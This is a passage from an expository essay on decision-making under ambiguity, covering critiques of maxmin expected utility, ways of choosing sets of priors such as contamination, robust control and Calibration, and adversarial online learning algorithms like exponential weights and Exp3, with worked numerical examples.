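Nehring also makes a more general criticism of any attempt to infer a state of mind from the 1989 theorem. He argues that a representation theorem is a compact redescription of behaviour. It may suggest a psychological explanation, but choices alone do not formally imply anything about the state of mind behind them.

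The set can exaggerate a person's doubts. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair but values a bet on either side at only 0.4. A set from 0.4 to 0.6 describes those choices, although the person has no doubt about the odds. The set can also understate doubts, a point Nehring credits to Marciano Siniscalchi. If Bob uses the weighted rule with w at 3/4 and takes every mixture in the urn seriously, he ranks all bets on the colour of one ball as he would under MEU with the range from 3/8 to 5/8.

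On this view, the opponent who picks the prior is only a way of picturing a calculation. The malevolent agent in robust control, a method for making decisions with a model that may be wrong, is perhaps one too. This helps answer part of the charge of pessimism. Ann uses a probability of 1/4 for black when she bets on black and 3/4 for black when she bets on white, so she can't be said to expect either colour to lose. Nehring rejects the description of MEU as paranoid because the worst prior isn't the person's belief. He thinks critics should look at the choices themselves, which he finds lacking in robustness because they often depend entirely on one extreme prior.

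The as-if reading is the weakest claim of the three, and so the safest. It is enough for an economist who only wants to predict Bob's next bet on the same urn. But she can't use it to predict what he will do after he learns something new, because that depends on why he valued the bet at 3/8.

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's attack

All of this assumes that Ellsberg's choices can be reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that the choices are mistakes. They criticized any theory that treats the choices as rational, gives up the sure-thing principle to allow them, and regards the dislike of ambiguity as a taste. Their criticism did not cover Bewley's incomplete preferences or minimax regret.

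One of their arguments concerns money already spent, and a 2008 draft of the paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, illustrates it with a numerical example. The example uses Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and a decision maker who follows MEU over every possible proportion. Before a draw, the decision maker can pay S for a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the decision maker bets on red or black and wins 10 if correct.

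Without the yellow prize, the best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 10/3. With it, the best plan is to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3 and the plan is worth 20/3 − S. So the decision maker pays if S is 3 but not if S is 4. If the ball isn't yellow, the decision maker has the same information and the same two bets to choose from whether or not they paid, and any payment can't be recovered. Yet someone who sticks to the plan bets on black after paying and on red after not paying.

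Calling this a sunk-cost error is a little unfair, because the payment also bought a prize that made black a good hedge. But the announcement has ruled out yellow, so it is hard to say why a hedge against yellow should still matter.

The decision maker could instead drop the plan. If they update every prior on the news that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red is at least 1/3 and the probability of black may be zero, so they switch to red. Someone who foresees this switch would rather commit to black without hearing the announcement, and so turns down free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider that as embarrassing as the sunk cost.

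They also offer a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's findings. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more than the person they approach, or can influence the odds. It therefore makes sense to be cautious, and people stay cautious in laboratories, where nobody is manipulating the urn. If that is right, the imaginary opponent in MEU reflects a habit learned from dealing with real ones, and when there is a real opponent, theorists should model it with game theory.

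As evidence they cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, which tested people's attitudes to ambiguity and whether they could reduce a two-stage lottery with known odds to a single chance by multiplying the probabilities. Of the subjects who could, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who couldn't were averse to it. This suggests error. But one would expect roughly the same result if people disliked having two layers of uncertainty, as in the smooth model, provided they disliked the second layer even when they knew all the odds.

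A special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009) printed the critique with several replies. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answered that the odd implications reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the example above, the decision maker gives up information but can then keep to a plan. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler also replied, and Hill cites them for the view that these theories' advantages in handling evidence can outweigh their difficulties with decisions made over time. Nehring agreed that economists had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity, but he wanted to keep the idea of ambiguity and replace aversion to it with a search for robust choices.

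Both sides call a person's behaviour irrational if an analysis of it, with no new facts, would embarrass that person. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, accepts that this makes rationality partly an empirical matter that can vary from person to person. His students never defended their choices when he showed them that a change of wording had swayed them, whereas people aren't embarrassed that they can't play perfect chess. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect the sunk-cost example to embarrass people, and it may well do so. But Savage knew the case against his Ellsberg choices well and still stood by them, so researchers need to ask people whether an analysis embarrasses them, rather than rely on an argument that it should.

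In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. That concession matters for reading the set of priors as belief, because their examples count against the MEU rule for completing preferences but not against Bewley's unanimity relation.

### What choices can reveal

Bets on the colour of a single ball from Bob's urn can't show which explanation of his choices is right, but other bets can rule some explanations out. When there are ten colours, people tend to bet on the unknown urn, even though a bet on the known urn is worth 0.1. The weighted rule with w at 3/4 values the unknown bet at 0.25, while the shrunken set with β at 1/2 values it at 0.05. The tendency therefore counts against the shrunken set, although the two rules agreed on every bet with two colours.

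Another test is to give Bob an extra utility of 1 whether he wins or loses. The bet on black is then worth 1.375 under both the weighted rule and the shrunken set, because both satisfy certainty-independence. In the smooth model with φ(x) = −1/x, it is worth about 1.458, so the uncertainty bothers him less when he is better off.

An experimenter can also change the information, for example by telling Bob that the urn has between 30 and 50 black balls. If he values the bet at 3/8 because his β is 1/2, he should now value it at 7/16. If he values it at 3/8 because he had already considered only that range, he has no obvious reason to change his valuation. This test assumes that he believes the announcement and that his taste for uncertainty stays the same.

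In *Relevance and Symmetry*, Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2011) found a way, in theory, to separate part of belief from taste. They point out that earlier methods, including the one from 2004, measure the rates at which a person would trade utility between events. Those rates depend on caution as well as belief, so the methods would give a range from 3/8 to 5/8 for Bob even if he took every mixture seriously. They propose asking only whether an event ever matters to the person.

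Suppose someone draws repeatedly from the urn, replacing the ball each time, and Bob regards all the draws as alike. He compares acts that differ only in what he gets if the long-run share of black is close to 1/4. Mixtures with about that share of black are relevant to him if he sometimes cares about the difference, however tolerant of uncertainty he is, and he gives them no weight if he never does. The method requires an unlimited series of draws, which an experiment can only approximate. Klibanoff and colleagues don't claim that it captures everything about belief, and it identifies the mixtures that matter to Bob without showing how likely he thinks they are.

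Asking people for reasons is easier. Gilboa and colleagues count stated preferences as observations, so an adviser could ask Bob which of his rankings he would defend to others and which he made only because he had to choose. They also mention a proposal by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer to let people postpone a choice at a small cost. Someone who pays to wait probably hasn't settled on a preference, and a forced choice would have hidden that.

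## Which priors belong in the set, 1964 onwards

Careful questioning might show which priors Bob uses, but neither questioning nor Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms can determine which ones he should use. This is the second standard objection to MEU, and it applies to sets of any size. Someone who admits every distribution turns down any bet they could lose, however good it looks. If they admit only probabilities between 0.29 and 0.31, they choose almost like a person with a single prior of 0.3 and have just as much trouble defending that number.

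If the set lies between these extremes, the farmer has to justify its limits. Suppose the lowest probability of a dry year is 0.2. Crop B is then worth 3.6, and A is worth more only if the highest probability is below 0.64. Deciding whether the highest reasonable probability is above or below 0.64 is no easier than deciding, with a single prior, whether the probability is above or below 0.54.

The recipes below replace the choice of a whole set with something smaller, usually one trusted model and a number. (Infra-Bayesians start instead from hypotheses that describe only part of the world.)

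### Contamination

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber considered measurement errors that follow a normal distribution except for a small fraction ε, which could follow any other distribution, perhaps because someone misread the instrument. One extreme reading can badly distort the sample mean. The median is much less affected by it, but is less accurate than the mean when all the errors really are normal. Huber found estimates between the mean and the median that minimise the greatest large-sample variance over all symmetric contaminating distributions. This applies Wald's approach to distributions close to a single model.

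The same construction gives a set of priors. Start with a best guess μ and admit every mixture (1 − ε)μ + εq, where q can be any distribution. The lowest expected utility comes from the q that puts all its probability on the act's worst state, so the value of an act is

(1 − ε) × (expected utility under μ) + ε × (worst utility).

Suppose an act has an expected payoff of 10 and a worst payoff of −100. With ε at 0.05, the act's value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so a guaranteed payoff of 5 is better. With ε at 0.04, the act's value is 5.6, so the act is better.

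Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, identified the preferences that lead to this formula. They added two axioms to Schmeidler's five. One requires that an act is never better than a lottery that gives the act's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. A person's preferences then determine μ. But ε appears in the axioms, so they give no basis for choosing between 4 and 5 per cent.

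*Worst-case expected utility* interprets a similar rule. The decision maker behaves as if there were one extra state, an unforeseen event, in which every act has the worst result it has in any ordinary state. ε is then the probability of a surprise, which a person can at least think about. But a real surprise could be harmless, or worse than anything on the list. The value of an act also depends heavily on its worst listed outcome. If the worst payoff is −1,000 instead of −100, the act's value falls from 4.5 to −40.5.

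When nothing disastrous is on the list, ε matters much less. A farmer whose best guess for a dry year is 0.3 prefers A to B for any ε up to about one half.

### Models that the data can't rule out

The set that the economists Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) use in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* comes from robust control. The decision maker has one fully specified model, the *reference model*, and admits every model within a certain distance of it. They measure distance by *relative entropy*. For an alternative model q and a reference model p, this is

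the average, under q, of log(q/p).

It is zero if the models are the same and larger when data from q would show more quickly that p is wrong.

Suppose the payoff has a normal distribution with variance 1 under the reference model. Moving the mean by m gives a relative entropy of m²/2, so a bound of 0.02 allows a shift of up to 0.2. Within this bound, an opponent who wants to reduce the expected payoff does best by lowering the mean by 0.2.

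To choose the bound, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, asked how often someone with the available data would pick the wrong model by choosing the one that makes the data more probable. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.2 apart, that is the one whose mean is closer to the sample average. With 100 observations, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the point halfway between the means is 0.1 from each, so the average falls on the wrong side about 16 per cent of the time. They also derived an upper bound on the error for models too complicated for this calculation. The corresponding bound in this example is ½ exp(−nm²/8), where n is the number of observations and m is the distance between the means, or about 30 per cent.

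For the farmer, the same entropy bound admits probabilities of a dry year from about 0.21 to 0.39 around a reference probability of 0.3. A century of rainfall records would leave roughly the same 16 per cent chance of error, so such records would justify about the range of 0.2 to 0.4 used in earlier examples.

This is a better defence of a boundary than contamination offers, because it depends on how much data there is. With 400 observations, a shift of 0.2 would be confused with the reference model only about 2 per cent of the time, and keeping the error at 16 per cent would mean cutting the entropy bound to 0.005. But somebody still has to pick the error rate, and lowering it to 5 per cent with 100 observations raises the bound from 0.02 to 0.054.

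Under this method, the opponent also can't assign a positive probability to an event that has zero probability in the reference model. A bound of 0.02 lets the opponent raise the probability of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 160, but if the probability starts at zero, it has to stay there. With contamination and an ε of 0.05, the opponent could raise it to 5 per cent in both cases.

Anderson and colleagues argue that for a decision maker who discounts the future, it isn't worth waiting for data to ease their doubts, because the data arrive too slowly. This is plausible for quarterly economic statistics, where 400 observations take a century, but much less so for a website that gets 400 visitors an hour.

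### The malevolent agent

Hansen and Sargent describe a malevolent second agent who chooses the model, but they don't think that this agent exists or that the decision maker should believe in it. Hansen and colleagues write that the minimising agent "helps the maximizing agent construct bounds". For example, a decision rule that earns at least 3 under the worst model in the set earns at least 3 under all the others. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, an online lecture, also calls the opponent imaginary.

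The mathematics supports this reading, because the same decisions can come out of a problem with no opponent in it. Instead of limiting relative entropy, one can charge the opponent a price θ for each unit of it. The lowest value that the opponent can then reach is

−θ log E[exp(−u/θ)],

where E is the average under the reference model. This formula contains no minimum and no second agent. It could equally describe someone who trusts the model completely and is more averse to risk. Hansen and colleagues show that a Bayesian with a suitably distorted belief would also make the same choices.

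The opponent's probabilities depend on the payoffs, as Wald's least favourable priors do, so they would be strange as beliefs. The online chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* therefore treats the worst-case prior as a device for finding robust rules, and as worth inspecting because it shows which doubts matter most to the decision.

On this view, following the rule does not require paranoia, but the resulting decision still depends on which priors are in the set. The economist Kenneth Kasa limits what his "evil agent" can do so that people in the model are not excessively pessimistic, and how pessimistic they are then depends on the limit.

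### Confidence intervals and experts

Gilboa and Marinacci observe that economists use confidence intervals in their empirical work, and argue that economic models should allow the people in them to be as aware of their ignorance as economists are. If 30 of the last 100 years were dry, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a dry year runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. This matches the entropy bound because both admit values within roughly two standard errors of the estimate. A 99 per cent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42. The farmer sows A in either case, so the arbitrary choice of confidence level does no harm here, though it would if the crops were closer in value.

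The method assumes that the years are comparable and the climate is stable. Knight's uncertainty arises when that assumption fails. In another of Gilboa and Marinacci's examples, Mary is thinking of investing in a beach resort whose profits depend on global warming. She can observe only one planet, and present conditions differ from those of past warmings, so she has no sample from which to calculate an interval.

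Mary could include in her set every probability that a qualified expert gives her, but then the set depends on whom she asks. The five calculators that John consulted about heart disease put his risk at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. If he had consulted only the first three, his range would have been 25 to 27 per cent. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that the researchers behind such calculators choose the predictors, the database and the statistical technique, so part of the range comes from those choices. Consulting another expert can also widen the set but never narrow it, which is odd because people usually seek more advice to become less uncertain.

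### Sets that never learn

Evidence can't narrow a set that contains every prior if the decision maker updates each prior separately by Bayes's rule, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, describe someone who knows nothing about a coin and sees it land heads 100 times in a row. That person's probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1.

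The beta priors from the success-rate example show why. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss under a Beta(a, b) prior is (a + 100)/(a + b + 100). For Beta(1, 99) this is 0.505, but for Beta(1, 999,999) it is still about 0.0001. However long the run of heads, the full set includes a prior under which the probability of heads on the next toss remains close to zero.

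The obvious remedy is to exclude the priors that change least in response to evidence. If the set runs only from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), the probability of heads ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 at first and from 0.505 to 0.995 after 100 heads. But the choice of 99 is itself an opinion about coins. Peden and colleagues add that anyone with such a set is certain from the start that an endless series of tosses will include at least one head, even though the set is meant to represent knowing nothing about the coin.

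They also tested this set in simulated betting. After every four new tosses, a player could do nothing, or could buy or sell at a random price a ticket that paid 1 if the next toss was heads. The players with the wide set used Hurwicz's weighted rule with three quarters of the weight on the best case, because it had performed best in earlier tests. They still earned less overall than a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

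Suppose the coin has landed heads in 8 of 9 tosses and a ticket costs 0.7. The Bayesian puts the chance of heads at 9/11, or about 0.82, and buys. The player with the wide set puts it anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98 and sells. A player who followed MEU with this set would neither buy nor sell. If the true chance is 0.9, buying gains 0.2 on average and selling loses 0.2. Peden and colleagues call this the *Ambiguity Dilemma*, because a set that represents ignorance better also performs worse. The contest somewhat favoured the Bayesian, since the coins' biases were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an even spread that suits a uniform prior.

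### Alpha Cut and Calibration

*Alpha Cut*, a rule the philosopher Seamus Bradley has defended, keeps a prior in the set only if the probability it gave the evidence is at least α times the highest that any prior in the set gave it. The decision maker can then start with every prior and still learn. With α at 0.75, one coin toss that lands heads narrows the range of probabilities for heads from 0–1 to 0.75–1.

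That is too fast, because a single toss is now enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, although a fair coin lands heads half the time. An α of 0.5 would keep the fair coin but not a fair die, which gives each number a chance of only 1/6. With enough possible outcomes, any fixed α above zero rejects a fair lottery after one draw.

Peden and colleagues found two further problems. After 200 heads in a row, the range is still 0.75 to 1. After three heads and one tail, a player who starts from the wide set assigns a probability of at least 0.73 to heads and at least 0.72 to tails. The player will therefore pay 0.6 for a ticket on each outcome, spending 1.2 to win exactly 1.

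Both of these results seem to me to depend on how Peden and colleagues apply the rule.

They cut the set twice, once for heads and once for tails, according to the probability each prior currently gives that outcome. If they instead judged each prior by the probability it gave the whole record of tosses, there would be only one set, and the two tickets could not both look cheap. After 200 heads, only chances of heads above 0.998 would survive. Either method leaves the problem with a single toss.

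*Calibration*, which comes from the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson, takes the range directly from statistics about the most relevant group. If 60 to 70 per cent of swans are white but hardly any Australian ones are, the Australian statistic applies to a swan in Australia. For a coin of unknown bias, the range is a confidence interval calculated from all the tosses so far, so a prior that responds slowly to evidence can't keep it from changing. One head in one toss gives a 50 per cent interval from 0.25 to 1, which still includes the fair coin's 0.5, and 292 heads in 292 tosses give an interval from 0.995 to 1.

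In the betting simulations, a Calibration player who began with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1 did about as well as the Bayesian. No other player with a range of probabilities has managed this so far. Peden and colleagues therefore prefer Calibration to Alpha Cut. They don't claim that it beats ordinary Bayesianism, because someone could offer a Calibration player a series of bets over time that guarantees the player a loss.

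The good result is weak evidence for combining Calibration with MEU, because it also required a confidence level of 50 per cent, which Calibration's supporters would almost never use in science, and a rule that gives the best case three times as much weight as the worst. At the usual 95 per cent level, the interval after one head runs from 0.025 to 1. A player who assumes the worst would pay ten times as much for a ticket on heads with the 50 per cent interval as with the 95 per cent interval.

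## Learning against an adversary over many rounds, 1956 onwards

The players in those betting simulations needed a set of priors, or a rule for building one, before the first toss. Someone who faces the same choice many times doesn't need such a set. In the mid-1950s, the statisticians David Blackwell and James Hannan found strategies that, over many rounds, do nearly as well as repeating the best single act would have done, whatever nature does.

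Wald judged a decision function by its risk, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, point out that risk has no definition without a probabilistic model. Learning theorists therefore compare the learner with a benchmark that faces the same data. *Hindsight regret* is cumulative regret against the best fixed act:

hindsight regret = (learner's total loss) − (lowest total loss of any single act).

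Suppose the farmer sows for 100 years and ten of them are dry. Always sowing A earns 900 and always sowing B earns 330, so a farmer who earned 850 has a hindsight regret of 50. Savage would have compared each year's payoff with that of the best crop for that year, for a total of 960. No strategy can guarantee earnings close to that total. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, explain why with a game of guessing heads or tails. A player who knew each outcome in advance would always win, but nobody playing against an opponent can guarantee winning more than half the rounds.

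### Blackwell and Hannan

Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with single-number payoffs. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers. A set of such lists is *approachable* if the player has a strategy that brings the long-run average payoff arbitrarily close to the set, whatever the opponent does.

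Blackwell's condition for a closed convex set is that, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected payoff is in the set. This is enough over many rounds, but not in a single round, because the player doesn't know which mixed strategy to reply to.

The farmer can use this by keeping two totals, the shortfall against always sowing A and the shortfall against always sowing B. The target is the set where neither total is above zero. A farmer who knew how often dry years come would sow the better crop and reach the target, so the target is approachable.

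The farmer can also use Blackwell's method to choose what to sow. Suppose that after ten years, five of them dry, A would have earned 50 and B 45, but the farmer has earned only 40. The shortfalls are 10 against A and 5 against B, so the farmer chooses between the crops in proportion to them, sowing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. In a dry year the expected payoff is 2, which changes the shortfall against A by −2 and the one against B by +4. In a wet year the expected payoff is about 7.67, and the changes are about +2.33 and −4.67. In both cases, 10 times the first change plus 5 times the second is zero.

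The expected change is at right angles to the line from the target to the current position, so the expected square of the distance to the target grows by at most a fixed amount a year, here 49. After 100 years the expected distance is at most 70, or an average of 0.7 a year, and after 10,000 years it is at most 700, or 0.07 a year.

*A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes Hannan's 1957 strategy as playing, in each round, a smoothed version of the best reply to the frequencies of nature's past moves. Hannan had been an army meteorologist in China during the war, where forecasters sometimes searched old records for days like the current one and predicted whatever had usually followed. Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* reports that the strategy's average hindsight regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n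 over n rounds. A strategy is now called *Hannan consistent* if its average hindsight regret is no more than zero in the long run.

Hannan didn't see that approachability applied to his problem, and Blackwell saw it only later. In *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010), Jacob Abernethy, Peter Bartlett and Elad Hazan showed how to convert any algorithm for either problem into an algorithm for the other. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines the harder question of whether the conversion preserves the speed of convergence.

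### Why the learner has to randomise

Suppose a learner must guess 0 or 1 in each of T rounds. If the learner's method is deterministic, an adversary who knows it can work out every guess in advance and choose the other number, so the learner makes T mistakes. Always guessing 0 and always guessing 1 would make T mistakes between them, so one of the two would make at most T/2. The learner's hindsight regret is therefore at least T/2, and regret per round does not approach zero as T grows.

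An unlucky sequence can do a learner as much damage as an adversary who reacts to its guesses. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, consider a learner who always guesses whichever of 0 and 1 has come up more often, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. This learner is wrong every time if the sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0.

A learner who guesses by tossing a fair coin expects T/2 mistakes on any sequence of T binary outcomes. The adversary may know the method and even the odds, as in von Neumann's games, but must choose each outcome without seeing the toss. However, this learner ignores past outcomes. If 1 comes up nine times in ten, the learner is still wrong about half the time, while always guessing 1 would be wrong in only a tenth of the rounds. The learner needs to adjust the odds to past outcomes, but not so sharply that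 an adversary can exploit them.

### Exponential weights

The standard way to do this is the *exponential-weights* algorithm, which Foster and Rakhlin credit to work by Littlestone and Warmuth, Vovk, and Freund and Schapire. There are N acts, each with a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and the learner sees all the losses once the round is over. Write Lₜ(i) for the total loss of act i after t rounds. In round t, the learner chooses act i with probability

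qₜ(i) = exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Wₜ₋₁,

where Wₜ₋₁ is the sum of exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(j)) over all the acts j. The *learning rate* η determines how fast the odds respond. At the start all the losses are zero, so every act has the same chance and W₀ = N.

The proof that this works tracks the total weight W. Let ℓₜ(i) be act i's loss in round t and mₜ the learner's expected loss in that round.

1. The total weight changes by the factor Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁, which is the average of exp(−η ℓₜ(i)) under the learner's odds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1, this is at most exp(−η mₜ + η²/8).
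2. Multiplying over all T rounds gives W_T ≤ N exp(−ηM + Tη²/8), where M is the learner's total expected loss.
3. The best act is one of the terms in the sum, so W_T ≥ exp(−ηL*), where L* is its total loss.
4. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner adapts slowly, while a large η increases the second because the learner overreacts. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

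M − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With N = 10 acts and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The learning rate is about 0.043, so the odds of choosing one act over another halve each time the first falls about 16 further behind the second. Choosing among a million acts instead of ten raises the bound only to about 263.

Bayesian updating turns out to be a special case. Suppose the "acts" are hypotheses that give probabilities for the next observation, and a forecast's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, the weights are the Bayesian's posterior probabilities from a uniform prior. Foster and Rakhlin show that the averaged forecast then loses at most ln N more in total than the best hypothesis, however many rounds there are and even if every hypothesis is false. (The same arithmetic describes someone who splits a stake equally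 among N betting strategies.)

### An adversary without pessimism

Learning against an adversary does not make the farmer cautious. Payoffs range from 0 to 10, so the bound for two crops over 100 years is about 59, or 0.59 a year. If one year in ten is dry, the farmer can expect at least 9 − 0.59 = 8.41 a year, compared with 4.62 from the maximin mixture.

The farmer gives up little even if the rainmaker is real. Whatever the share of dry years, the better crop averages at least 4.62, so the farmer can expect to average at least 4.03 over a century and closer to 4.62 over a longer period.

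Nature is assumed to be as hostile as in Wald's model, but it now tries to increase the learner's hindsight regret instead of lowering the payoff. A run of dry years lowers the farmer's payoff, but it also lowers the benchmark and leads the farmer to sow B. To cause regret, nature has to make one act better than the others without letting the learner find out which in time. In effect, this is Savage's minimax regret with a whole history of weather as the state.

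It also gives a different proof of von Neumann's theorem. If the rainmaker sees the farmer's odds every year and chooses the worse weather, the farmer can expect no more per year than someone who moves first can guarantee. But over many years, the farmer averages nearly what the better crop earns against the actual share of dry years, which is at least what someone who moves second can get. The amounts for moving first and moving second can therefore differ by no more than the regret per year, which shrinks to zero, so they are equal.

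The guarantee covers only the total over all rounds. For a single year, the farmer's bound is 5.9 units on a scale of 10, which is of little use. The guarantee doesn't help Mary, with her single beach resort, or anyone whom one bad round could ruin.

A fixed act can also be a poor benchmark. If dry and wet years alternate, always sowing A averages 5, while a farmer who noticed the pattern would average 8. To address this, Fudenberg and Levine sort the rounds into categories, using only information available beforehand, and compete with the best act in each category. A farmer who sorts years by the previous year's weather would soon learn this pattern. The number of categories has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because if every year had its own category, the benchmark would again be perfect foresight.

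### Seeing only the chosen act's loss

The farmer can work out what the other crop would have earned, but a doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't find out how the patient would have done on another. Problems like the doctor's are called *bandit problems*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, imagine a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round.

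The *Exp3* algorithm estimates the missing losses and then applies exponential weights. If the learner chose an act with probability p and incurred a loss of ℓ, Exp3 records a loss of ℓ/p for that act and zero for all the others. These estimates are correct on average. For example, if an act has a 1/4 chance of being chosen and would lose 0.5, Exp3 records 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5.

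Such estimates are noisy, so the guarantee is weaker. With K acts and n rounds, the bound on regret is √(2nK ln K), or about 679 for ten acts and 10,000 rounds, compared with 107 when the learner sees every loss. Much of that increase is unavoidable because some act gets at most n/K tries, too few to tell whether it is better than the rest by about √(K/n). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this to prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least √(nK)/20 in some random environment.

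### When nature reacts

In the models described so far, nature could be hostile without reacting to the learner. An *oblivious* adversary may know the learner's algorithm, but it fixes all the losses before the first round. A *reactive* (or adaptive) adversary can base each round's losses on what the learner did earlier.

Exp3's guarantee is for *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner's expected loss with the lowest expected loss of any fixed act. Hindsight regret instead uses the act that turned out best, which may have been partly lucky. For example, if two fair coins are each tossed 10,000 times, the coin with more heads will have on average about 28 more than the expected 5,000. The distinction disappears against an oblivious adversary, because the losses are already fixed, but against a reactive one, a bound on pseudo-regret need not bound expected hindsight regret. A variant called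 Exp3.P does bound it, by keeping every act's probability above a minimum and adding a small bonus to its estimates. But for ten acts and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 2,680.

Low hindsight regret can also be the wrong goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Fudenberg and Levine consider an opponent who plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating at first and then copying the player's previous move. Someone who always defects earns 104 over 100 rounds and has no hindsight regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move the opponent made. Someone who always cooperates earns 300 but has a hindsight regret of 200, because always defecting would have earned 500 if the opponent had kept cooperating.

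Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, note that an algorithm could even keep its hindsight regret low by provoking the adversary into making every act bad. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by playing one fixed act from the start, given how the adversary would have responded. In the example above, always defecting has a policy regret of 196 and always cooperating has none.

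Policy regret is a better measure of what the learner gave up, but no algorithm can keep it low against every reactive adversary. Arora and colleagues proved this with an adversary that picks an act y which the learner has some probability p above zero of choosing first. If the learner chooses y in the first round, every act loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, no act ever loses anything. The learner's policy regret is about pT, where T is the number of rounds, so it grows in proportion to T. Hindsight regret is zero, because after the first round all acts are equally good or bad.

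Learning can't help when the learner can discover a mistake only by making it and can't undo it. If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can still learn by repeating each choice for a block of rounds and treating the block's average loss as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary has forgotten everything before the block, so the remaining losses are the ones that a fixed act would have produced. Longer blocks waste fewer rounds but leave fewer observations. With the best block length, policy regret grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for hindsight regret. The learner doesn't need to know m, though a longer memory makes the bound larger.

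*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that hindsight regret has no natural interpretation against a reactive adversary, which seems too strong. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that game-theoretic equilibria are defined similarly, by whether a player would gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. Fudenberg and Levine think hindsight regret suits a player who meets a new anonymous opponent every round. It also suits the farmer, since the weather doesn't depend on what one farm grew last year.

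### Random and adversarial worlds at once

The pessimism objection still holds in a mild form. If each act's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an algorithm built for an adversary explores more than it needs to. Algorithms for this setting often do the opposite of maximin and choose the act that is best in the most favourable environment consistent with the data, a principle Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the act disappoints, the learner still learns something about it, whereas a learner who assumed the worst about an unfamiliar act might never try it.

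The pseudo-regret of these optimistic algorithms grows only like ln n. With two acts whose average losses differ by 0.1, it is guaranteed to be at most about 600 after a million rounds, compared with about 1,665 for Exp3. After 10,000 rounds, however, Exp3's guarantee is better, at about 167 compared with 410. A deterministic optimistic algorithm also has no protection against an adversary who can predict its choices.

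In 2012 Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins sought a single algorithm with guarantees for both random and adversarial losses, without advance information about which kind it would face. Their *best-of-both-worlds* algorithm first treated the losses as random and switched when they looked adversarial. Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang improved on this approach in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016).

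More recent algorithms tend not to switch. They choose the odds that minimise the estimated past loss plus a penalty for concentrating on a few acts. Exponential weights is the case where the penalty is based on entropy. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), work from 2019 onwards made this method optimal in both kinds of world. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) adds that the method can also be nearly optimal when an adversary corrupts some of the data in an otherwise random world.

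Much of the work since then extends the double guarantee to harder problems. In *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025), the learner chooses a combination of items after seeing information about the round, and the algorithm doesn't have to list every policy. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) covers a network of learners who exchange messages only with their neighbours. The algorithm's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in an adversarial setting and grows logarithmically in a random one, although nobody yet knows the best achievable rate for the random case.

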